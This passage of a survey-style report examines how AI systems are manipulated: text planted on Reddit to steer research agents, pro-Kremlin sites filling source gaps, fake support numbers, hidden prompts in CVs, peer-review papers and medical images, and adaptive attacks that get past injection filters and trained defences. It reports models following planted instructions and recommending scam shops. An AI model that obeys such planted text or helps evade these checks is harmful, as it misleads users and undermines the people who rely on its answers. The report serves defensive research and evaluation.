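The test favoured the attacker by assuming that the search engine would show the new comment in its snippet, when it might choose another part of the page. The researchers therefore also added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, altering up to three threads per topic. The agents named the product in 18% to 31% of reports. Neither test accounted for moderators deleting the comment. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

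The study reached the public in June 2026 through press reports such as Antipov's (2026) *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"). The researchers did not attack ChatGPT, because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. They could only count what the commercial agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, or three citations in 176 reports. OpenAI's agent therefore looks much less exposed to this attack, although it may read pages that it does not cite.

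### Where reliable sources are scarce

Results varied greatly by topic. When a search returned the altered page, the agents named an invented brunch restaurant in Detroit in 30% to 89% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Questions about weight-loss supplements were almost impossible to attack with this method because the searches rarely returned the same user-written page twice. Zhang and colleagues think health authorities' websites dominate those results.

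The results were different for supplements with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. After an early version of the study came out, moderators of a Reddit group on medical supplements said people were already planting text there to influence AI answers. The researchers then collected 460 questions from similar groups, all about such substances, and planted praise for a compound that does not exist. The compound appeared in 46 of the 460 reports (10%). The risk therefore depends on whether anyone reliable has written about the particular substance, so "health" is too broad a category for judging it.

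An attacker can also create a source gap by inventing the subject. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist made ChatGPT tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. Presumably nobody had published anything about his hot-dog eating before, so a search found nothing to contradict his claim. Claims about the invented Apollo-9 wristband had the same advantage. These cases show that chatbots will repeat a claim that no source contradicts, but they are poor evidence of how chatbots handle claims that reliable sources have already addressed.

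### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about source gaps concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites have few human readers, and in early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested that their purpose might be to influence AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

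NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's interpretation later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. In their own audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions about topics that mainstream media had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited the network because few other sources were available, and that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

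Part of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each false claim in three ways, one of which imitated someone who wanted to spread it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but a poor measure of what an ordinary user will see. The wording of questions also mattered in an October 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. The institute put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources that the institute linked to the Russian state, and the share was higher for loaded questions than for neutral ones.

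Both explanations could be true. A network that publishes millions of articles may fill source gaps on purpose, and a chatbot may cite it only because nobody else has covered the subject. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same questions with the network's pages removed from the search results and compare the answers. The audits did not do this. They also cannot show whether the network has affected any model's training, since the links in the answers suggest that the chatbots retrieved the pages while answering.

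The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Blocking the network's sites would stop chatbots from citing them, but other propagandists could still fill the gap. If gaps are the main problem, chatbots should say more often that they found no reliable source. The trend has been the opposite. In NewsGuard's regular audit of ten chatbots, which covers false claims from many sources, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Live web search was becoming common in chatbots at the time, which gave them material to answer almost any question.

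Israel appears to be involved as well as Russia. In August 2026, the Guardian reported on a website that claimed to belong to a US think tank but had Israeli funding and apparently aimed to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the site published about a hundred reports, containing more than half a million words, in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had built the site and had received nearly $1 million from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Publishing so much text so quickly is good evidence that the site was meant to influence chatbots, but nobody has shown that it changed any chatbot's answers.

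### Fake support numbers

Scammers also use these methods, planting fake customer-service numbers for chatbots and AI search to find. In September 2026, the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described one such campaign, known as Dark Sourcery. As Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) explains, someone asks an AI service how to cancel a flight and gets a number that looks official. The person who answers sounds professional but charges far more than the airline would.

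Scammers post phone numbers on social media and on government and university websites, whose addresses look trustworthy. They add emojis and unusual characters that get the numbers past spam filters, but AI systems can still read them as phone numbers. Thousands of new posts appear every day, and the numbers can remain available in archived copies after a website deletes the original.

The researchers found active attacks on customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. This figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot gives out a fake phone number or how many people call one.

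Support numbers are a good target because companies often make their own hard to find. Customers then ask one another online, where a scammer can post a false number. The Cornell study gives some indirect evidence of this. Of its 11 topics, the two with the most recurring user-written pages were cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service and cancelling Amazon Prime, and both included questions about customer-service numbers. For one agent, 48 such pages came up repeatedly for Xfinity, compared with one for weight-loss supplements.

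Nobody took responsibility for fixing the problem. Most of the affected companies that the researchers contacted replied that their systems had not been breached. Google said that misleading AI-generated information fell outside its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the findings, arguing that a model's answers vary between queries.

OpenAI's reasoning is a poor fit for this kind of attack. Suppose a chatbot gives the scammers' number in 2% of answers. A tester who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it, because 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. If a million customers asked, about 20,000 would get it. To find out whether the attack works, a company has to ask many times and measure how often the number appears.

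### Risky shops in chatbot answers

In November 2026, Podqi, a brand-protection company, measured how often answers from Perplexity, ChatGPT and Gemini showed risky online shops, meaning sites that impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knock-offs. It asked questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy each brand's products and what its regional websites were.

Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Podqi collected 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. That total would fit 15 questions per brand for each chatbot (151 brands × 3 chatbots × 15 questions). If the answers were split equally among the chatbots, about 610 showed a risky site.

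Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Assuming equal numbers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of the cases where it showed a risky site, which implies that the other two chatbots together did so in only about 3% of theirs.

Podqi's test measures exposure to risky sites, but it does not prove manipulation because Podqi did not trace how each site got into the answers. A fraudulent shop can appear because a scammer planted text for chatbots to find, but also because it ranks well in an ordinary search or has copied a real shop's name and wording. Podqi also sells a service against this sort of fraud, chose the questions itself and decided which sites counted as risky. The figures are a useful warning about these three products, but they cannot be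 used to estimate how often a typical shopper meets a scam.

A lack of genuine sources probably explains some of the results. Smaller brands, which have fewer genuine pages about them, seemed to fare worst. Questions about regional websites were also more likely to bring up risky shops, and if a brand has no website for a particular country, only an impostor's site can match the question. By June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found an extreme case, which TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) also reported. ChatGPT was recommending copies of the websites of well-known brands that had closed down. The copies existed to steal customers' payment details, and no genuine sites remained for ChatGPT to recommend instead.

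### Poisoning as protest

Some people plant false information because they object to AI itself. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless, and warns of collateral damage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group devoted to the idea started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August.

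The group's best-known success was a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after a bite from the vice president. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary that gave this date and cause of death. The summary has since changed.

Source gaps can exist even for someone as widely covered as Trump. Before the hoax, hardly anyone would have written that he did not have rabies. If a claim is strange enough, few or no reliable pages will contradict it, at least until journalists notice and publish a denial.

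The activists want to corrupt what models learn, but they probably affected only what DuckDuckGo retrieved. The summary repeated a specific recent date and could be corrected within weeks, whereas a falsehood learned in training would normally have taken longer to appear and to remove. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI developers would tolerate some poisoned data to get the natural language on Reddit. Developers can also filter out a group that openly states its purpose more easily than a scammer who pretends to be a satisfied customer.

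Reddit says it has expanded its use of AI to detect coordinated fake activity. It says it now blocks 23 million views of spam a day and that users see 20% less spam as a result. It has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire. People who read the whole post would probably recognise the satire, since it also gives the vice president's age as 205, but DuckDuckGo's summary left out the age.

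## How can people tamper with automated decisions about loans, jobs and medical care?

A false input to an automated decision can prevent a particular person from getting a loan, an interview or the right treatment, whereas a false answer from a chatbot misleads whoever reads it.

Lenders usually work from a table with a row for each applicant and columns for facts such as income and the number of missed payments. Changing a row to get a better decision is an evasion attack, but a far more restricted one than changing the pixels of an image. The applicant cannot edit the columns that come from a credit bureau, and the lender's software can reject a row if other columns contradict one another.

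### A loan application on the wrong side of the line

Suppose a lender calculates

*z* = 2 − 4*u* − 0.5*n* + 0.1*a*

and approves the loan if *z* is at least 0. Here *u* is the share of available credit the applicant is using, *n* is the number of recent credit applications and *a* is the age of their oldest account in years. The formula is invented, but real scores use similar facts. An applicant with *u* = 0.6, *n* = 2 and *a* = 3 gets

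2 − 2.4 − 1 + 0.3 = −1.1

and the lender refuses.

Waiting for the account to age would take another 11 years. The two recent applications are already on record, and even without them the score would be −0.1. That leaves *u*. Say the applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000, and the card companies report balances to the credit bureau once a month. Just before the reporting date, the applicant moves $3,000 of the debt to a lender that does not report to the bureau. Now *u* = 0.3, and the score is

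2 − 1.2 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.1

which is enough for approval. The applicant still owes $6,000, so the estimated risk has fallen but the real risk has not.

The applicant's change, written *d* as for other attacks, must be zero in every column the applicant cannot influence, and the altered row must still make sense. Some changes also take more effort than others. *CaFA* (2025) describes a method for generating attacks that respect a database's integrity rules and keep the attacker's effort low, and presents both conditions as necessary for a realistic test.

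### Most simulated loan attacks produce impossible loans

The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = *L* *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A standard evasion attack adjusts each column of data separately, so it may describe a loan that cannot exist. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14, but the attack may reduce the instalment to $310 without adjusting the amount, interest rate or term to match.

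*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by attacking neural networks trained on several financial datasets, including loans from the US lender Lending Club and online card payments. In one version, the researchers ran an ordinary attack and discarded the impossible records afterwards. In another, they repaired each record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment. In the last, they also blocked changes to columns that an outsider could not influence.

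| How they ran the attack | Valid records with a changed prediction, Lending Club | Valid records with a changed prediction, card payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard impossible records at the end | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repair records at every step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Repair records and block protected columns | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The figures are averages over three runs. A lender that used only the first test would wrongly conclude that its model was almost immune, because the attack was bad at producing valid loans. In the last test, the attack changed the model's prediction for about a tenth of the roughly 27,000 loans in the test set.

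The changes were small. Values in numerical columns could move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, which in another set of Lending Club loans would be about $6,200 of annual income or 2.4 percentage points of credit use.

Blocking the protected columns nearly stopped the attack on the card data, because most of the useful information was in columns that a fraudster could not change. On the loan data, the attack worked about as well using only the columns a borrower can influence. The reported rates imply that it changed about 2,830 predictions both with and without the block.

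These counts include predictions that changed in either direction, and the attacker knew the model's internals, so they don't measure how many bad borrowers would get loans. When Zeng and colleagues used an attack that could only query the models, it changed about 2,800 predictions by the neural network but only 290 by a tree-based model, a type many financial firms use.

### What adversarial training recovers

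Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, was the most useful defence for the neural network. Zeng and colleagues measured how well the network ranked future defaulters as riskier than other borrowers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing would score about 0.2 because a fifth of the loans defaulted. The ordinary model scored 0.308 normally and 0.105 under attack, which is worse than guessing. With adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under attack. Trimming extreme values before prediction left the score under attack at 0.105, because the attack made small, plausible changes.

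A defended model should raise suspicion if it performs better under attack than an ordinary model performs when it isn't attacked. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) reported and explained a more striking case. They trained three kinds of model on about 396,000 Lending Club loans and let attackers change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balances, credit use, loan purpose and postcode.

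The chance that a model ranked a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one fell from about 0.90 to between 0.855 and 0.878 under attack. The attacks did more damage to the models' ability to identify defaulters, which matters most to lenders. One model, a transformer, identified 75.9% of defaulters on unaltered data but 50.5% under an attack called DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to the data that would reverse the model's decision.

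Adversarial training against a simpler attack, which moves every column by a fixed amount, raised the transformer's ranking score under that attack to 0.980, well above its original 0.905. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the fixed change leaves a pattern that the model learns to recognise. The ordinary models' results for good borrowers were also identical with and without the attack, which suggests that it altered only defaulters' records and that signs of alteration therefore predicted default.

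The retrained transformer identified 68.4% of defaulters who left their records alone and 94.4% of those who used the attack it was retrained on, so a sensible applicant would leave the record alone or try a different change. The retraining helped somewhat against DeepFool, where the model identified 64.6% of defaulters, but gave no protection against random extreme changes. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more balanced results, though an adaptive attacker could look for a change outside the mixture.

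The original ranking score of 0.90 may also be unusually high. The same models did much worse on loans from another lender, Prosper, although the overall pattern was the same.

A lender can also make its data harder to manipulate. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking influential figures against outside sources. In the invented example, the lender could average credit use over six months. Moving the debt for one month would then reduce *u* only from 0.6 to 0.55, giving a score of −0.9. To get the loan, the applicant would have to keep the debt hidden for six months.

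### Hidden text in CVs

Applicants were hiding text in CVs before employers used language models. Zhang and colleagues found CVs from 2019 with hidden skill lists, presumably meant for keyword searches. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned about the trick. In their other dataset, the share also fell, but the number of such CVs grew because there were more applications.

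The CVs came without hiring outcomes, so they do not show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. In controlled tests reported in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and asked models to label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then hid text in the profile and counted the attack as successful if the label improved.

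| Model | Instruction to approve | Keywords | Invented experience | False notice that the job's requirements have changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |

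The false notice worked best against most models. It misstates the job's requirements, for instance by claiming that the job is now open to beginners, and contains no praise for the candidate. The two GPT-5 mini rows show that the same model can be far more vulnerable when it reasons less before answering, a setting an employer might choose to save money. Companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are out of date, but the effect of this setting is worth testing on any replacement.

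Hidden keywords were the least effective method against most models, yet skill lists are the most common hidden text in real CVs. Applicants may be using a poor method, or they may know something about hiring software that the experiment left out. Zhang and colleagues point out that many systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job advertisement. Hidden keywords could help at that stage, which Mu and colleagues did not test.

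Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to judge 61 pairs of candidates and jobs. All three agreed on only 20 pairs, and in 19 of those they judged the candidate unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these unsuitable candidates when their profiles had not been tampered with, but upgraded an average of 42.2% of them, across models and attacks, when the profiles contained hidden text. The sample of 19 is small, but these were the clearest rejections in the set.

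Tampering can also overturn a clear difference in experience. In a second experiment, Baxi and colleagues ranked five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years'. They describe weaker candidates overtaking stronger ones as occasional, but it was the normal result when DeepSeek-V3.2 was given a command to rank the candidate first. The command raised the less experienced candidates by 6.5 places on average. Their original average position could not have been lower than 8th, which is the average if they filled all of the bottom five places, so the command must have brought them to an average of 1.5 or better.

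### Catching hidden text without punishing honest applicants

General-purpose detectors of prompt injection work poorly on CVs. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs, because most hidden text reads like an ordinary CV. The third found 87%, but more than 99% of the CVs it flagged had no hidden text.

Comparing what a page shows with what software extracts from it works much better. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors looks for tiny, invisible or background-coloured text and uses a language model to judge whether the text seems to be deliberate manipulation. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV, and about 86% of its alarms were correct in a manual check. A slower method, which gives a model images of the pages, was right about 93% of the time. hireEZ, the recruitment company that supplied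 the CVs, now uses both in its products.

The cheaper detector flagged 2,030 CVs in the full collection. At 86% precision, about 280 of those applicants had probably done nothing wrong. The false alarms included decorative text and fragments of watermarks left by document converters, so an employer that automatically rejected every flagged CV would reject some people because of the template or converter they used.

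Telling the screening model to watch for cheats can also harm honest candidates. In Mu and colleagues' test, the model accepted 46.2% of honest candidates without defences and 33.7% after they added a rule to reject anyone trying to cheat. When they also trained the model to notice foreign instructions, it accepted 26.8%, about four in ten fewer than without defences. Even with both defences, the false notice about job requirements still worked 41% of the time.

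The choice of model affected honest applicants even more. Without any tampering, one of three models accepted 80% of the candidates and another accepted 20% of the same people. An employer worried about a 1% rate of hidden text should probably first check what share of candidates its own model accepts.

### Papers that address the reviewer

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge submitted papers, and some reviewers use chatbots to help. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to these chatbots in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on a public preprint server. Most of the instructions told the chatbot to write a positive review or recommend acceptance. Three included a detailed outline for the review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses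 to mention. The true number is probably higher, since authors could remove the text before making a paper public.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the author. A real trap could be an instruction for the chatbot to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the score.

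Evidence on how well hidden instructions work is mixed. Lin cites a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own trial, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested various hidden instructions on commercial models using 26 papers and found the models vulnerable, though some attacks did not work well.

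Better evidence comes from conferences that used the same technique against reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare ai peer reviews* (2026) reports that the instructions caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models. In each case, the chatbot must have followed the hidden text, and the reviewer failed to notice. An author's hidden instruction could reach a chatbot in the same way, although changing a review's verdict may be harder than leaving a trace in its wording.

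ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because people who had submitted them had broken its rules on using AI in their own reviewing, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Another large conference, NeurIPS, also planted hidden instructions in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer objected that setting traps for reviewers damages the trust that reviewing depends on.

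In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML said that authors who hide instructions in a paper to get a favourable review commit misconduct, even though reviewers are not supposed to use chatbots. It compared this to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though reviewers are not allowed to accept one. ICML accepts hidden text intended to detect AI use.

Publishers have no common policy on AI in peer review. In July 2025, Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Lin also cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, of which 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance.

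Banning reviewers from using chatbots reduces the number of chatbots that read hidden instructions in papers, but some reviewers will ignore the ban. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence instead gave every paper submitted to its 2026 conference an AI-written review alongside the human ones. Authors then knew that a model would read their papers, so the organisers had more reason to remove hidden text first. The AI reviews contained no scores, which limited what an author could gain from hidden instructions.

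### Medical advice and medical images

A patient usually has no reason to corrupt the information behind their own diagnosis. Tampering is more likely to come from a patient who wants a particular drug, a clinic that earns more from a serious diagnosis, a company promoting a medicine, or someone who wants to hurt the patient.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions inside medical images could mislead models that read both images and text. They ran 594 attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found all four vulnerable. Some instructions that were too faint or small for a person to notice easily still led a model to give harmful answers.

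*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and chatbots and inserted text that the patient would not see. The chatbots gave the attacker's recommendation in 94.4% of the 108 attacked conversations. The attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 tests of the most dangerous scenarios, which involved drugs such as thalidomide that can severely harm a fetus. These tests used small, cheap models. In a much smaller trial with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations.

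The attacker in that study could already insert text into the conversation, for example through a malicious browser extension. Getting that access may be the hardest part of a real attack, and the success rate does not measure how often attackers would get it.

An image can mislead a medical system without containing any text. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) describes a skin-cancer detector that classified images with ruler markings as melanoma, because most of the cancer images in its training data contained a ruler. The flaw was accidental, but a clinic that earned more from cancer treatment could exploit one like it by laying a ruler beside a harmless mole.

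These studies used simulations or test images, so they do not show whether anyone has attacked a real patient this way. Such an attack could be hard to recognise because doctors and chatbots also make ordinary mistakes. Shukla and colleagues interviewed managers, developers and security experts at 15 organisations and found that they struggled to tell a tampered AI output from one that was valid but surprising. If a hospital does not keep the exact image and text that the model received, investigators may have nothing to examine.

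### When does adapting to a rule become tampering?

The loan applicant could have reduced *u* to 0.3 by repaying $3,000 from savings. The formula would still give 0.1, but the applicant would owe half as much and probably be a safer borrower. Moving the debt lowers *u* without making the borrower less risky. Forging a bank statement would produce the same number using false information.

Moving the debt is harder to judge than repayment, which is plainly honest, or forgery, which is plainly dishonest. If the lender asks about all debts and the applicant leaves out the new one, that is deception. If the lender asks only for permission to check the credit record, the applicant has said nothing false, and the lender has chosen to rely on a figure recorded on one day a month. In that case, changing the rule would be better than treating the applicant as an attacker.

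Robustness tests mostly ignore this distinction. Zeng and colleagues, for example, let a borrower change the amount and length of the loan, among other things. Someone who asks for a smaller loan because the lender refused a larger one has changed the input to get a different decision. But the smaller loan is also easier to repay, so a model that resisted this "attack" perfectly would be worse at judging loans.

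A CV can mislead an employer even if everything in it is true, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether an applicant has tampered with the process. An applicant who learns Python and adds it to a CV has become a better candidate, and one who describes existing experience in the job advertisement's words helps the employer find it. But hiding a list of skills where only the software can read it is misleading even if every skill is real, because the recruiter cannot question the list and an honest applicant could have shown it openly.

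Hidden text is therefore good evidence of manipulation in a CV, but not in every document. The conferences' traps were also hidden, and ICML defends them because they expose rule-breaking without favouring any paper. Auer objects that they treat every reviewer as a suspect. Both arguments depend on who hid the text and why, which a detector cannot determine from the font colour.

### Who pays for a manipulated decision?

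If a borrower hides debt and then defaults, the lender loses money and may charge other borrowers higher interest rates to cover the loss. The borrower can also end up with a loan they cannot afford. Approving the loan doesn't have to mean rejecting another applicant, because a lender can usually approve one more.

Job applicants compete for a fixed number of interviews, so each manipulated CV on the shortlist takes a place from another applicant, who has no way of knowing. The employer may not notice either if the person who manipulated the CV does the job adequately. Scientific conferences with limited space have a similar problem. Employers have less financial reason than lenders to look for tampering, because much of the harm falls on people they never meet.

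Sometimes the victim is the person being assessed. Suppose the loan applicant actually repaid the $3,000 and now scores 0.1. A thief then uses the applicant's name to apply for a credit card. The number of recent applications rises from two to three, the score falls to −0.4, and the lender refuses a borrower it would otherwise have accepted. No test of the model would reveal a fault, because the formula has correctly processed a false record. The applicant may find out only by checking that record, and can then dispute the application they never made.

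## Which defences for language-model systems hold up against an attacker who adapts?

Unlike a loan formula, a language model can follow instructions planted in the text it reads. Defences can act on that text before the model reads it, on the model itself, or on the model's output before it affects anything else. Many of these defences do well in their designers' own tests but fail against an attacker who studies them and tries again.

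### Why a good test result can mislead

A typical test runs a fixed collection of attacks against a defence and reports the share that succeed. Nothing in the collection responds to the defence. An adaptive attacker sees an attempt fail, changes it and repeats this until something works. Write *D* again for all the changes the attacker could make, *A* for the fixed collection, and *s*(*d*) for the success rate of one change *d*. The two kinds of test then measure different things:

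fixed test: the average of *s*(*d*) over *A*

adaptive attacker: the highest *s*(*d*) that the attacker can find in *D*

Suppose 99 of 100 wordings of an attack never work and one always does. A fixed test of all 100 gives a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds the wording that works succeeds every time.

The gap can be nearly that wide in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another team whose attacks beat each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. The gap was narrower in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which compared defences on the small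 model Qwen3-4B. The strongest attack's average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when attackers could adapt, but some defences that had looked best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

An attacker needs feedback to adapt, which sellers can get from a public assistant but job applicants rarely get from an employer. This gives employers little protection, because someone with a copy of the same screening software could develop a trick and share it with applicants.

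### Filtering what comes in

A filter checks each page, CV or email before the main model reads it, and blocks or flags anything that looks like an injection. Many filters are small language models, so the direct cost is one inexpensive model call per document. Developers can also leave the text in place and help the model distinguish it from the user's request. Spotlighting marks the outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

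These methods have a poor record against adaptive attackers, according to results collected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Attackers got past spotlighting and sandwiching more than 95% of the time, and past the detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor more than 90% of the time. Another detector, Attention Tracker, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark and all of them after a trivial change. If a filter is itself a language model, an attacker can also manipulate it with instructions in the text it is checking.

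Filters that look for instructions also tend to miss false claims that contain no instructions, which is why general-purpose detectors did badly on CVs. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text should hold up better against an attacker who adapts, because the obvious way to evade it is to make the hidden text visible, and a recruiter could then read it.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

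Developers also train models on examples containing planted instructions and reward them for continuing with the user's task. This doesn't raise the cost of each answer, but it works best against the kinds of attack included in the training. In the results that Narisetty and colleagues collect, 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, one published method of this kind.

Commercial models have quickly improved at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports injection tests in each model's system card, a document on the model's capabilities and safety. The figures below come from Narisetty and colleagues for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for the later models.

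| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Not reported | 5.5% after 15 |
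| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Not reported | 2.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% overall | Not reported |

A model that is safe in one setting can be easy to attack in another, as the two rows for Opus 4.6 show. Extra safeguards around that model lowered the 78.6% success rate only to 57.1%. Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The measured rate was 63%, which implies that some scenarios resisted almost every attempt while others were easy to attack.

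Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce it about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, and also that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

### A stronger attacker changes the score

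By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public Gray Swan contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether these low rates meant that prompt injection was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an attacker plants text to try to make an AI agent take an unrelated but harmless action. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading.

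The researchers chose harmless actions because a model may refuse a harmful one for the harm alone, without resisting the injection. This makes the test unusually relevant to recommendations, since naming a particular monitor also looks harmless.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, another copy of Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack in 87 of the 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, and in 66 when it had up to 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 scenarios at the lower limit and 10 at the higher one. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted in only one scenario at the higher limit. All the Gemini models ran without Google's additional defences. In a smaller test with those defences on, the researchers' attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

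Three weaker Gemini models had failed to beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 queries. A company that tested only with those models would have reported perfect resistance, and that result would have been out of date as soon as attackers got a stronger model.

### The Injection Paradox

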